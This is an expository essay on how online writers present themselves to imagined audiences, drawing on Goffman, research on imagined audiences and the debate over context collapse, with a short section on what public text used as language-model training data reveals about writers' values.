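# Imagined audiences, context collapse and self-presentation in online writing

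## Goffman's front and back stage, and what counts as a value in a text

Self-presentation is what people do to shape others' impressions of them. Sociologists first studied it in face-to-face settings, where speakers can see who is listening. People who write online usually cannot see their readers, so they write for an imagined audience, a mental picture of who will read the text. The actual readers may be quite different people. They may also include groups the writer would normally keep apart, a merging that researchers call context collapse. All this affects how writers behave and how much others can learn about them from their writing.

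A woman with an office job posts on a public account: "Stayed till nine to get the report out. So proud of this team." A close friend, her mother and her manager all read it. The friend knows that she has been applying for other jobs since the spring. Her mother gathers that she is doing well and working too hard. Her manager sees loyalty. Nothing in the post is false. She did stay late, the report went out, and she may well have felt proud. But she might value hard work, her colleagues, her manager's good opinion, the wage or her mother's peace of mind, and any of these could have led her to write the same two sentences.

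### Goffman's model of performance

Erving Goffman's *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956) gave the study of self-presentation most of its vocabulary. Goffman, a Canadian-born sociologist, had spent a year among crofters (subsistence farmers) on one of the smaller Shetland Isles, and many of his best examples come from there. He revised and expanded the book for an American edition (Goffman, 1959).

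Goffman's model comes from the theatre. A performance is everything a participant does on a given occasion that influences the other participants in any way. Those others are the audience, and they perform too. A performance need not involve deceit. A performer relies on a front, the standard equipment that an audience uses to work out what sort of situation it is in. The front includes the setting, such as furniture and decor, and the performer's clothes, badges of rank, age, manner of speaking and facial expression. People usually pick a front from a small stock rather than invent one. Goffman noted that in 1950s London, chimney sweeps and perfume clerks had both taken to wearing white lab coats, which made both jobs seem clinical. The post about the late evening also has a ready-made front, since plenty of people before its writer have announced that they are proud of their team, and her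 readers know how to take it.

Impression management is the work of keeping such an impression going. The performer takes precautions, and the audience tactfully lets small slips pass. People also manage impressions in teams, whose members co-operate to stage one performance and therefore know and keep one another's secrets. Her colleagues are a team in this sense. If the report ran late because two of them had forgotten about it, they are in the best position to contradict her, but they are also the least likely to do so.

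Goffman separates the expression a person gives, chiefly in words, from the expression a person gives off, which others treat as a symptom of something unsaid. One crofter's wife would listen politely while a visitor praised her cooking and watch how fast he lifted the fork to his mouth. Performers can learn to fake such signs, but Goffman thought that observers generally have the advantage. A reader of a post has much less to observe, only the wording, the hour and perhaps a photograph, and the writer could redraft the wording as often as she liked before anyone saw it. Goffman confined his model to people in one another's physical presence, and moving to text removes much of the evidence that his observers used to check what people told them.

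Goffman writes directly about values in two places. In one, he argues that people keep up a surface of agreement by hiding their own wants behind statements of values to which everyone present feels obliged to give lip service. In the 1956 version, he had written only that everyone present was likely to give it. The later version is a claim about norms because it describes a felt obligation. In the other, he argues that a performance tends to display the "officially accredited values of the society" more than the person's behaviour as a whole does. If he is right, anyone who tallied people's values from their performances alone would overcount the official ones.

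People tilt their self-presentation towards whatever their audience honours, which does not always make them look more respectable than they are. Some Shetland men who had long ago given up crofting still wore the crofter's leather jerkin and rubber boots in public, and enjoyed their modern comforts in the kitchen. American college women misspelled long words in letters to boyfriends who liked to correct them. Adam Smith, whom Goffman quotes in a footnote, had noticed vain men who claimed fashionable vices they did not have. To correct for this tilt, one would have to know who the audience was.

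### Front region, back region, and the missing true self

The front region is where people give a performance. The back region, or backstage, is where they knowingly and routinely contradict the impression the performance fosters. In the Shetland tourist hotel, the front was the dining room, where guests got middle-class British service from staff who kept a proper distance from the owners. In the kitchen, the fourteen-year-old scullery boy and the owner, a man over thirty, called each other by their first names, and everyone ate boiled fish and potatoes in the island manner, often out of soup bowls.

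For Goffman, a region is front or back only relative to a particular performance. An executive's office is a front region when it displays his rank to visitors, and a back region when he shuts the door and loosens his tie among equals. Even then he has an audience, because teammates want one another to think them loyal and discreet. They also keep up each other's morale, and watch themselves when the group includes people of different ages, ethnic groups or sexes. In the wartime shipyards of the American West Coast, men dropped their voices to a mutter when they swore near women workers, although the women could be heard using the same words. A researcher therefore cannot assume that people were themselves in the kitchen, or that finding its equivalent will show what somebody really values.

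Informality has rules too. An etiquette guide that Goffman cites allowed cheap or coloured paper for letters inside a firm, where fine letterhead would be wasted, but warned juniors against ordering personalized memo pads, because in some offices these were a mark of status. People may even feel obliged to relax in front of colleagues, and the relaxation can become more of a pose than the performance it was meant to relieve. So if the woman who stayed till nine tells a group chat that she can't stand the place, she is still writing for an audience, and if everybody there grumbles, she may exaggerate how much she minds. The chat adds evidence because its audience differs from the post's, but that evidence isn't conclusive.

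Goffman distinguishes the performer from the self that an audience attributes to them. In his conclusion he describes that self as a dramatic effect, which a successful scene produces. The performer, however, can learn, daydreams about triumph and exposure, and feels deep shame. Goffman also calls performers sincere if they believe in the impression they foster and cynical if they neither believe in it nor care what the audience believes. This makes sense only if somebody is there to do the believing, which counts against the strongest reading of his conclusion, that there is nobody behind the performances and so nobody to hold values. When he calls people "merchants of morality", more occupied with seeming to meet standards than with meeting them, he is describing them as performers. The same people also have to live by some standards when they decide what to do.

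A performance can also become sincere. The couple who ran the Shetland hotel came from crofting families, and at first they set aside their own ideas of how to live to provide what guests expected. After four or five years, they were turning middle class themselves and growing fond of the people their guests took them to be. Their show for customers was becoming, at least in part, their own view of a good life, so by the fifth year it would have been wrong to dismiss it as insincere.

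### Keeping audiences apart

People perform differently for different audiences, so they have a reason to keep those audiences apart. In what Goffman calls audience segregation, a performer makes sure that the people who see him in one role do not see him in another. Goffman takes the underlying idea from the psychologist William James, who wrote that a man has as many social selves as there are groups whose opinion he cares about. Some French Canadian priests, for instance, liked to swim with friends but avoided swimming with parishioners, because they could not keep the distance expected of a priest while at the beach. Audiences often prefer this separation too, as when a customer who wants a quiet dinner does not want to hear about the waitress's troubles.

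Sometimes a person walks in on a performance meant for someone else. The performers can switch to an act that suits the newcomer, as a quarrelling couple will when a slight acquaintance turns up, or they can loudly welcome the newcomer into the show already under way. Goffman thought that neither usually works very well, and that embarrassment is the normal result. Both remedies also require the performers to notice the newcomer. The woman with the public account does not know when her manager reads her post, or whether he has, and because the post is already published, she cannot change her tone as he reads it.

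Goffman's book should be used with some care as evidence. He told readers that his illustrations range from respectable research to memoirs by colourful people, that his framework fits Anglo-American society and may not apply elsewhere, and that pressing the stage analogy so far was partly "a rhetoric and a maneuver". He offered distinctions worth trying out in case studies, but he did not measure how much people's statements depart from their convictions, and the book provides no way to estimate it.

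### Meyrowitz and broadcasting

Joshua Meyrowitz, a communication scholar, extended Goffman's model to electronic media in *No Sense of Place* (1985). Walls and doors mattered to Goffman because they control who can see and hear what. Radio and television can change this without changing the physical setting, so Meyrowitz proposed defining a social situation by its pattern of access to information. He treated physical place as only one of the things that determine that pattern.

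Meyrowitz's best-known case is Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate of the 1960s. Carmichael could use different styles with black and white crowds as long as he met them separately. On the air he addressed both at once and had to choose. He kept the style he used with black audiences, which stirred them and alarmed many white listeners. A speaker in that position can also settle on a manner between the two, which Meyrowitz called a middle region. It is more guarded than the old backstage and less formal than the old front. Researchers later applied the same reasoning to the internet. But few people ever broadcast, and those who did knew they were on the air, whereas a person who posts two lines about work online may think only of her friends.

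### Held values, expressed values, norms and traits

To ask what her post reveals, we have to distinguish four things that people don't separate in everyday speech. A held value is something a person gives weight to in living and judging. An expressed value is something a person presents as important in a given text. A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow, and that they enforce with approval or disapproval. A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way, whether or not the person approves of it.

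Any reader can see that the post expresses diligence and pride in colleagues, and it would express them even if she had meant none of it. She may be following a norm, since people in her office may expect one another to thank the team in public, and a colleague who never did so would look cold. The post may also reflect a trait, since a conscientious person finds it hard to leave a report unfinished even when she thinks it pointless. Two sentences are weak evidence of the values she holds. Better evidence would be what she chooses when she has to give up one thing for another. If she refuses a better-paid job so as not to leave her colleagues short-handed, that suggests she lives by the pride she expressed. If she leaves at the first offer, the pride may still have been sincere, but it mattered less to her than the money.

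The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that ten basic values recur across cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, and people differ mainly in how they rank the ten. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. In these terms, her post expresses achievement and some benevolence (concern for the people close to one), while she herself might rank security highest.

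Conformity makes the distinction harder to apply. Schwartz defines conformity as restraint from acts that would upset others or break their expectations, and it is a value that people hold. A writer who softens a post so as not to worry her mother is hiding one thing she cares about and acting on another. A text influenced by its audience is therefore still linked to the writer's values, but indirectly, and a reader who has only the text cannot tell which value she acted on.

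### Public text as training data

Language models have given the question a practical side. A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers build one by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until its predictions fit a huge body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Much of that text is collected by web crawlers, which are programs that fetch a page, follow its links to other pages, and store copies of what they find. Crawlers mostly reach pages that anyone can open without a password.

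Her post could end up in such a corpus if the site allows crawlers. Her job applications almost certainly could not, and neither could what she told her friend about them. When a model learns about human values by predicting public text, it learns only from what people wrote where others could read it. To what extent does that text record the values its writers hold, rather than only what they were willing to let a friend, a mother and a manager all read?

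## The imagined audience: whom writers think they are addressing

*Knock, Knock. Who's There?* (Litt, 2012) defines the imagined audience as "a person's mental conceptualization of the people with whom he or she is communicating". This audience can differ from the people who actually read a post. A woman's friend, mother and manager might all read her post about a late evening, but she may have had only one of them in mind, or somebody else. The imagined audience can be detailed, as when a writer anticipates how her mother will react to a sentence, or it can be little more than a sense that somebody is out there.

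The actual audience is whoever reads the text. The potential audience is everyone who could read it, which on a social network depends mainly on the privacy settings. An addressee is whoever the writer openly directs a message to, for instance by putting a name on the envelope. These can all be different people. If a man complains to his bank on Twitter and starts the message with the bank's account name, the bank is the addressee. He may be picturing four or five friends who will enjoy the joke at the end, and most of his readers may be strangers searching for news about the bank.

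The imagined audience is worth distinguishing from the generalized other, though some writers treat the terms as synonyms. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead used "generalized other" in *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934) for a person's general notion of what the members of their community expect. Children learn it partly through organized games, because playing on a ball team requires them to keep in mind what all the other players expect. People consult the generalized other even when they have nothing to communicate, as when somebody feels bad about leaving litter on an empty beach. An imagined audience belongs to a particular message, and it may consist of three friends whose standards are nothing like the community's. The two concepts are most similar when a writer pictures only "the public", because she then relies mostly on her sense of what people in general expect, and her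 text would reflect the norms of her society rather than those of particular readers.

### An older problem for writers

Long before social media, the literary scholar Walter Ong argued in "The Writer's Audience Is Always a Fiction" (1975) that writers have to make up their readers. Unlike a speaker, a schoolboy told to write about his summer holiday has no listeners in front of him, and it isn't obvious whom he is supposed to be telling. Ong thought the boy would invent his readers best if he had read something like *Tom Sawyer* and could borrow the kind of reader Mark Twain wrote for.

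Ong also showed that a text contains signs of the reader its writer invented. Hemingway opens *A Farewell to Arms* by mentioning "that year" and "the river", as if the reader already knew which ones he meant. This casts the reader as an old companion, and actual readers have to take on that role. Similarly, the office worker wrote in her post that she had stayed to get "the report" out and was proud of "this team", which suggests that she was writing for people who knew about both. This is weak evidence, though, because Hemingway wrote like that for strangers, and many people write like that online out of habit.

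In 1984, the writing scholars Lisa Ede and Andrea Lunsford distinguished the audience addressed, the actual readers of a piece of writing, from the audience invoked, the one the writer constructs. Despite its name, the audience addressed corresponds to the actual audience rather than to the addressee. Some teachers had urged students to research their real readers, while others followed Ong and stressed the invented ones. Ede and Lunsford argued that good writers attend to both.

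In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) applied these ideas to social media. They thought that a Twitter user's imagined audience strongly resembled Ong's fictional audience. However, a novelist's readers are mostly strangers who never reply, whereas a Twitter user's readers can answer back. She cannot tell exactly who they are, but she knows that some of them are people she sees every week. According to Marwick and boyd, users worry far more about a parent or an employer reading their posts than about a stranger reading them.

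### Whom people say they have in mind

Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users questions such as "Who do you imagine reading your tweets?" and "Who do you tweet to?" They posted the questions to their own followers, many of whom passed them on. They also sent them to users from the site's public stream of messages, holders of the most-followed accounts, and some people with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers. 181 users sent 226 answers. Marwick and boyd sought variety rather than a representative sample, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common each answer is.

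People with few followers typically said that they wrote for friends, though one meant the people she followed and another meant the people she knew offline. Several had in mind an ideal reader much like themselves, such as "a fellow nerd". People with large followings spoke more often of fans or a community, and some managed them deliberately. Brooks Bayne, who had 95,000 followers, used hashtags to sort his conversations into "silos" that included politics, technology and bacon. But some people with large followings still imagined a small audience. The film blogger Harry Knowles mostly pictured his friends, though he knew that many others were reading, and another highly followed user hoped that his readers were "a very small group of very forgiving people". Some respondents also thought of a parent, partner or boss who might object, whom Marwick and boyd call the nightmare reader.

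A few people said they tweeted to nobody, or only to themselves, though all of them had followers. Respondents could answer the researchers privately or in a public reply, and someone who says publicly that she writes only for herself is also telling her followers what sort of person she is. Marwick and boyd suspected this, suggesting that such answers might be a self-conscious rejection of the idea of having an audience.

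For *Who Do They Think They're Talking To?*, Brake (2012) used Google to find publicly readable personal blogs from around London and emailed a questionnaire to 237 bloggers. From the 150 who answered, he chose 23, aged between 16 and 64, and interviewed each for an hour or more. Most did not keep a close watch on who was reading, although Goffman's work might lead one to expect this of people who publish private matters. Only six had used software that counts visitors, and three of them had little enthusiasm for it. One of the six, a charity administrator in his early twenties, stopped looking after he was horrified to find that almost nobody was reading. Only two interviewees wanted a better way to identify or track their readers. On the whole, the bloggers seemed to imagine the readers they would have liked and to assume that those readers were sympathetic.

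Brake sorted their blogging by whom they wrote for and whether they expected an answer:

| Intended readers | No reply expected | Reply expected |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | Narrowcast | Dialogic |
| Strangers | Broadcast | Telelogic |

He added a fifth type, self-directed blogging, for people who wrote as a kind of therapy, as a substitute for company or for its own sake, and to whom readers were marginal. None of the 23 bloggers was wholly self-directed, and some described their blogs in contradictory ways within a single interview. Ong would probably have expected this. He thought even a diarist writes for an invented reader, because people don't normally talk to themselves in paragraphs.

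In *The Imagined Audience on Social Network Sites*, Litt and Hargittai (2016) asked people about the audiences for particular posts, because people asked about their audience in general may tidy up their memories to give a general answer. In a two-month diary study, 119 American adults of varied backgrounds reported on 1,200 of their posts, about ten each, and Litt and Hargittai interviewed 30 of them afterwards. Sometimes the writer had an abstract audience in mind, such as "the public". At other times the writer had a targeted audience, made up of one or more of four kinds of tie: personal (such as friends and family), professional (such as colleagues), communal (such as people with the same hobby) and phantasmal (such as a celebrity who is unlikely ever to see the post). Most targeted audiences included only one kind of tie, and friends and family were the most common.

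*The Imagined Audience in Social Media* (Sun, Ghazali and Abdul, 2024), a review of 17 studies, reports that 51.7% of respondents had an abstract audience in mind and 48.3% a targeted one. But the same person's audience typically changed from one post to the next, so the figures make better sense as shares of posts. On that reading, people had nobody in particular in mind for about half of their posts, which suggests that not everyone online is writing to a few friends.

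Litt and Hargittai found that writers' imagined audiences changed from post to post even though their privacy settings often stayed the same. The office worker could write about the report on Tuesday with her colleagues in mind and about a recipe on Wednesday with only her sister in mind, from the same account and to the same followers. Her settings would be the same for both posts, so they would not show whom she had in mind.

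### How many readers people think they have

People also misjudge the size of their audience. Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, used its logs to measure the error in *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (2013). They studied about 222,000 American users who shared only with friends, and recorded how many friends saw each status update and link these users shared in June 2012. They counted a friend as having seen a post if it stayed on the friend's screen for at least 0.9 seconds.

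The researchers then surveyed some of these users. One group, of 589 people, looked again at their own latest post, which was at least two days old, and guessed how many people had seen it. The median guess was 20, and the median actual audience was 78. Bernstein and colleagues define the error as

$$\text{relative error} = 1 - \frac{\text{perceived audience}}{\text{actual audience}}.$$

If someone guessed that 20 friends had seen a post when 78 had, the error is 1 − 20/78, or about 0.74, and the guess was about 26% of the true number. The published figure is 27% rather than 26% because the researchers calculated each respondent's error separately and then took the median. The median respondent thought that 6% of their friends had seen the post, while the median post had reached 24%.

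A separate group of 542 people guessed how many people usually saw what they shared. Their median guess was 50, while the median actual audience was 180. This second comparison is less reliable, because the researchers counted every friend who had seen at least one post in the past month, and respondents could reasonably have taken "usually" to mean something stricter.

The guesses also barely indicated who had the larger audiences. A linear model relating guessed to actual audience size explained only 4% of the variation. Nearly a quarter of respondents admitted that they had simply guessed. Others based their estimates on likes and comments (one multiplied the likes by four) or assumed that a fixed share of their friends had looked, but neither method did better than guessing.

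Likes and comments are poor evidence of how many people saw a post. Across the full sample, the typical post that received neither had still reached about 29% of the writer's friends, and most such posts reached between about 2% and 55%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people may find it more comfortable to believe that nobody saw a post than that many saw it and nobody liked it. People may also judge from the friends they see posting, and forget those who read without ever replying.

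A post that stays on a screen for a second has not necessarily been read, so the true error may be somewhat smaller. The researchers thought it unlikely, though, that their logs overcounted readers fourfold, which would be needed to remove the effect. Their respondents were also active users who chose to answer a survey at the top of their feed. The study compared only the sizes of the estimated and actual audiences, so it doesn't show who the overlooked readers were. If the office worker had guessed 20, her manager might have been among the 20 she had in mind or among the 58 she had not thought of. The 27% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the audience a writer takes into account.

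### Closeness, and what people choose to post

Yao, Taylor and Leiser Ransom (2024), in *Who's Viewing My Post?*, studied what shapes the imagined audience and what it is associated with. They asked American Instagram users to recall whom they had pictured for ordinary posts, which stay on a profile, and for Stories, which disappear after a day. They compared 1,270 cases, describing each imagined audience by its size, diversity, specificity (how definite the picture was) and how close the user felt to the people in it. Users tended to picture a less diverse and less close audience for Stories, although this depended on what they hoped to achieve by disclosing something.

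Of the four measures, only closeness was associated with more intimate disclosure; size, diversity and specificity were not. This evidence relies on memory and is correlational, so people may confide because they are thinking of close friends, or they may think of close friends because they have something to confide. Lew and Flanagin (2024) found a related pattern after posting, with people most committed to what they had said on social media when they presumed that those close to them knew about it. This fits Goffman's observation that a performance can become sincere, and it suggests that an audience may influence what writers come to value as well as what they write.

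The imagined audience can also determine whether people post something at all. For *My People Already Know That* (2022), Hodson, O'Meara and colleagues showed 27 Canadian adults two World Health Organization graphics in the summer of 2020, one about masks and one about vaccines, and asked whether they would share them. Participants who were willing to share usually spoke of "the public" or their community. Those who were unwilling often described an audience of people like themselves, who already knew the information. One of them mentioned contacts who believed conspiracy theories about vaccines, but discounted them because they weren't part of her immediate circle.

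The question was hypothetical, and some people may have decided whether to post first and then thought of an audience that fit. Still, the answers show why silence is poor evidence about values. Several people approved of vaccination but would have posted nothing in favour of it because they assumed that their readers approved too. If many people reason like this, public text will underrepresent the views that groups of friends share, and a researcher who counted posts would underestimate how widely people hold them.

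Writers also adjust how they try to earn trust. In *Audience-Aware Credibility*, Rieh, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 22 bloggers and found that they signalled their credibility according to who they thought their readers were. Writers can change their manner in this way without changing the values they express, a distinction that matters for the theory of audience design.

### Readers whom software selects

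Most of this research concerns services where the writer or reader had befriended or followed the other. Sun and colleagues, who searched for studies in August 2024, list Facebook among the platforms in 12 of their 17 studies and TikTok in none. In a recommendation feed like TikTok's, software shows each post to people it predicts will be interested, many of them strangers to the writer. The friend list limited the size of the audience in the Facebook study, but it doesn't in such a feed, so there is little reason to expect the 27% figure to hold there.

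People don't necessarily picture their readers less accurately on such a feed. The audience may change completely from one item to the next, which makes past replies a bad guide. But if the software sends a post about fishing mainly to people who like fishing, a woman who pictured fellow anglers would be right about what most of her readers cared about, even if she was wrong about how many there were and who they were. Their interests may be what matters most for how she wrote.

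### What a wide readership fails to show

Marwick and boyd point out that people may understand that their audience is potentially limitless and still act as if it were limited. Brake's interviews and the Facebook study mostly support this. A writer who posts publicly is therefore not necessarily on guard against everyone who could read the post, and the breadth of its actual audience does not show whom it was meant to suit. Readers the writer never thought of, including any AI developers who later copied the page, could not have influenced her choice of words.

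Someone who writes for a few sympathetic people may be franker than the public setting suggests, but the text still isn't a direct record of her values, because friends are an audience too. What the office worker meant by "so proud" depends largely on whom she had in mind. If she was picturing her team, she was mainly thanking them, but if she was picturing her manager, she may have wanted him to notice how late she had stayed. The best way to find out would be to ask her soon after she posted it, and she might say she had been thinking of both.

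## Context collapse, and the dispute over how often it happens

The office worker would probably never tell her friend, her mother and her manager about her late evening in one conversation. She might grumble to her friend but would discuss only the report with her manager. On her public account, all three get the same two sentences. This is context collapse, which the communication researcher Jessica Vitak defined in 2012 as "the flattening out of multiple distinct audiences in one's social network", so that people from different contexts receive a single message.

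Context collapse is the reverse of Goffman's audience segregation. The definition does not require harm or embarrassment, so the post counts as context collapse even if all three readers like it. But many researchers use the term for the trouble merged audiences can cause, which is one reason they disagree about how common it is.

### From "collapsed contexts" to context collapse

The American researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, discussed "collapsed contexts" in her 2002 thesis at the MIT Media Lab, drawing on Goffman and Meyrowitz. In talks over the next two years, she applied the idea to Friendster, an early social network where gay men, computer enthusiasts and regulars at the Burning Man festival had realized they were all on the same site. She also pointed out that people mix audiences offline, and often drink to deal with the awkwardness.

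The anthropologist Michael Wesch used the phrase "context collapse" in a 2008 lecture on YouTube and in an article the following year. He was describing a person talking alone to a webcam, who cannot know in which of countless possible settings people will watch the recording. On Friendster, by contrast, each group had found out who the others were. The term has since covered both known groups that meet and unknown contexts that might meet.

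In 2013, boyd wrote a blog post about the history of the term "context collapse" because other academics kept asking whether she had coined it. As far as she could tell, she first used it in print in the Twitter article with Marwick, and she could not remember why they had changed the wording. She didn't think she and Wesch had built directly on each other's work.

Researchers have since broadened the term further. According to *‘Whose context collapse?’* (2016), they often use it to mean that online text is widely distributed, has multiple authors and reaches elusive audiences. Pagh (2020) applies it to activities, as when people struggle to divide their time and attention among several practices in one context. In a study of teenagers, Sarmiento (2024) proposes a "multidimensional" version that includes the distortion of time as well as the flattening of audiences. A claim that context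 collapse is common or rare is therefore hard to assess without knowing what the researcher counted.

### Possibility, awareness and event

Even when researchers are discussing only audiences, they use the term for three different things. Sometimes they mean that a technology makes it possible for audiences to merge. The Society Pages' *context collapse a literature review* (2013) summarizes boyd's 2010 argument that users of social network sites have to manage context collapse and audiences they cannot see because content on these sites is persistent, replicable, scalable and searchable. *People, posts, and platforms* goes further and claims that media technology does not currently allow people to separate their audiences effectively. In this sense, the office worker's post was a case of context collapse from the moment she published it, even if only her friend ever read it.

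Sometimes they mean the writer's awareness that audiences may merge. The office worker might hesitate over "so proud" because her manager could see it and think she was angling for a promotion. *Collapsing occupational identities on social media* describes how this fear creates tension for people who present themselves to several audiences, and treats it as particularly emotive for those early in their careers. A writer can have this fear even if the reader she worries about never looks, and she can also forget a reader who does, as many people in the Facebook study by Bernstein and colleagues probably did.

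In its third meaning, context collapse is an event in which the wrong reader reacts. For example, the office worker's manager might comment under her post that overtime needs his approval, and her mother might read the comment too. The office worker then has to answer him in front of her mother, or delete the post and hope that few people noticed.

Almost every public post involves context collapse in the first sense. The second sense applies less often, since the people in Litt and Hargittai's diary study mostly pictured only one kind of reader when they pictured particular readers at all. Events are probably much rarer still, since most posts annoy nobody. Researchers who agree on all the facts might therefore disagree about whether context collapse is everywhere or hardly ever happens, because they define it differently.

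### Collusion and collision

Jenny Davis and Nathan Jurgenson (2014) divided context collapse into context collusion, in which people merge audiences on purpose, and context collision, in which audiences meet without anyone intending it. A wedding is a typical case of collusion, because a couple invites colleagues, grandparents and old school friends to the same room and hopes they will get on. People do much the same online when they announce a birth to everyone they know.

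People sometimes want a mixed audience. The office worker may have chosen her public account because she wanted her mother and her manager to see the same good news. She may not have planned for her friend, who knows about the job applications, to see it too. The post would then be a collusion with regard to her mother and manager and a collision with regard to her friend, so a post does not always fit into just one category.

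Classification is harder when somebody other than the writer brings the audiences together, which the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom has called forced context collapse. If a colleague sends the manager a screenshot of the group chat in which the office worker said she couldn't stand the place, the colleague merges the audiences deliberately, but the office worker has no part in it. In 2014, a blog called Racists Getting Fired did this on a larger scale, republishing racist remarks that people had made online and urging readers to send them to the writers' employers. Even if one approves of the blog, the writers experienced a collision that somebody else had planned. Davis and Jurgenson's distinction therefore works only if one specifies whose intention counts, and it has to be the writer's when the question is what the writer was trying to express.

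Forced collapse also makes the first sense of the term less useful. Anyone who can read a message can copy it, so audiences can technically merge for the group chat as well as for the public post. But she wrote the two very differently because she expected different people to read them. The screenshot doesn't show the manager directly what she values either, since the chat also had an audience.

### Facebook in Mardin

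The best-known challenge to the theory comes from the anthropologist Elisabetta Costa, who spent 15 months in 2013 and 2014 studying young people's use of social media in Mardin, a town in the Kurdish region of Turkey. She carried out more than 100 in-depth interviews, collected almost 300 questionnaires and observed people online and offline. In *Social Media as Practices* (2017), Costa argued that other researchers had generalized from Anglo-American habits and mistaken context collapse for a property of the technology. One young man in Mardin could hardly believe her when she told him that people in Milan and London tend to have only one Facebook account.

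People in Mardin commonly had two, three or four Facebook profiles. Fatih, a 35-year-old who owned a furniture shop, had twelve, including separate ones for relatives, work friends, female friends and foreign girls. Two were in the names of his small children, and he would not discuss two others that he said were for politics. Besim, an 18-year-old student, had a public profile with more than a thousand friends, where he posted flattering photographs of himself. He had a second under a false name for joking with schoolfriends, and a third for his girlfriend and a few close male friends. He hid the second profile from his girlfriend because she disapproved of his having other girls as Facebook friends. When he went to the seaside, he sent pictures of himself in swimming trunks to schoolfriends on WhatsApp, because his relatives would have found them disrespectful on his public page.

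Costa found that Facebook users in Mardin routinely kept their audiences apart, and most could not imagine using the site any other way. This suggests that Facebook's design is not enough on its own to produce context collapse. It is also strong evidence against the claim in *People, posts, and platforms* that people cannot separate audiences effectively. The finding counts against Sarmiento too, who follows boyd in calling context collapse inherent to mediated technologies, unless "inherent" means only that it could happen.

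The public profiles are harder to interpret because relatives, neighbours and family friends all looked at them, and so seem to form a merged audience. Costa compares these profiles to weddings, which for many years were the only public events in Mardin where men and women met and different extended families gathered. Guests dressed up, watched one another and competed for prestige, and everybody knew the rules. She examined photographs that 200 people had posted, and most were formally posed self-portraits in which they looked straight into the camera. She concludes that people had recreated a familiar setting online and imagined the same audience as at a wedding.

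Costa and her opponents therefore describe weddings differently. Davis and Jurgenson say a wedding merges contexts on purpose. In 2010, boyd treated weddings as an exception, a collision that people often script to keep everyone comfortable. Costa treats a wedding as a context in its own right. She has a good point, because people who regularly meet as one audience, under rules they all know, no longer have to work out how to behave each time. But the rules still constrain them. Besim kept the swimming trunks off his public page because he knew exactly who would see it.

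This matters to anyone who studies values through public posts. Costa (2016), in *Social Media in Southeast Turkey*, found that public-facing social media in Mardin was more conservative than offline life, although social media had also given men and women new ways to communicate privately. A researcher who saw only the public pages would overestimate how conservative the town was. The finding comes from one town, and Costa did not quantify the difference, so it cannot be used to correct estimates elsewhere. But Costa observed the same community in public posts, in private messages and in person, and the finding fits Goffman's claim that performances overrepresent official values.

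In an online seminar on Costa's paper in May 2017, other researchers questioned whether it refuted the theory. Gabriele de Seta thought her data supported it, because people who had lovers, gossip and family honour to worry about were skilfully preventing a collapse that was a constant threat. He suspected they might have learned to do this from past collapses. Jordan Kraemer, who had found people in Berlin managing several audiences in similar ways, also thought the people in Mardin were successfully avoiding context collapse. She added that if people had to maintain and delete so many accounts, Facebook was probably not designed for the way they lived.

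Costa conceded that collapses occurred. A young woman from a "modern" family had posted pictures of herself dressed for a dinner. Her own family thought the dress acceptable, but her boyfriend's conservative family did not. She could not hide the pictures from his family, so she eventually deleted them. Sometimes somebody posted an improper image on a friend's page, and the friend removed it at once, hoping nobody had seen it. People also sometimes broke the boundaries between accounts on purpose to damage a person's reputation, which is forced context collapse in McMillan Cottom's sense. But Costa insisted that these were exceptions. Anyone who eats an apple might choke on it, she argued, yet nobody calls apples a threat to life, so researchers should study what people do with a technology and not what could go wrong.

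The comparison with the apple is not quite fair. People take little trouble to avoid choking on apples, but Besim changed his privacy settings before posting any photo for his girlfriend, and by Costa's own account people's greatest fear about Facebook was that somebody would steal their photographs and use them to dishonour the family. Her case is stronger if the comparison is with closing a bathroom door. People do that for privacy, but it would be odd to describe their lives as a constant struggle with exposure. If separate accounts were as ordinary as that in Mardin, the theory exaggerates how confused and anxious people are, though it correctly identifies something they were guarding against.

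Costa's evidence from one town is enough to show that context collapse does not follow automatically from Facebook's design, but not that it belongs to Anglo-American culture. To show that, she would need to compare many places, including some English-speaking ones where people also keep their accounts apart. Pagh agrees with her that collapses are not built into platforms and likewise found people working to minimize them. In the version of her paper published in 2018, Costa proposed the term "affordances-in-practice". An affordance is something that a technology makes possible for its users, and Costa's term emphasizes what it makes possible for people who use it in a particular way.

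### A quarrel among Polish migrants

The sociolinguists Szabla and Blommaert studied the question through a detailed analysis of one conversation, a March 2016 discussion in a Facebook group for Polish migrants in the Netherlands. One might have expected context collapse there, since the group was large and many members did not know one another. A television journalist whom they call Ala had asked to hear from Poles working in Dutch greenhouses. Over five days, 65 people took part in the discussion, and her post drew 192 responses.

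Six minutes after Ala posted, a woman mocked her spelling mistakes, and this comment alone drew 57 replies. About an hour after posting, Ala edited her post to explain that she had left Poland at age four. Other people argued about whether Polish workers complained too much, mostly without addressing her. Yet the participants generally knew who was talking to whom. They tagged one another by name, used the reply function, told people off for going off topic and moved sensitive matters to private messages. In one stretch of eleven replies, four women kept up four overlapping conversations. One of them mistook another's defense of Ala for an attack, but learned of her mistake and apologized within minutes.

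From this, Szabla and Blommaert argue that the theory wrongly assumes conversations used to be simple exchanges between people who knew exactly whom they were addressing, and that social media then brought stable groups together. In their view, people usually do specific things, such as ask somebody a question or defend somebody from an insult, rather than address an audience. Each of these actions creates its own context, with its own participants and rules. On this account, contexts in the Facebook discussion multiplied and expanded without collapsing. Szabla and Blommaert would keep the term "context collapse" for the smaller number of cases in which people are uncomfortable because they cannot tell who is reading.

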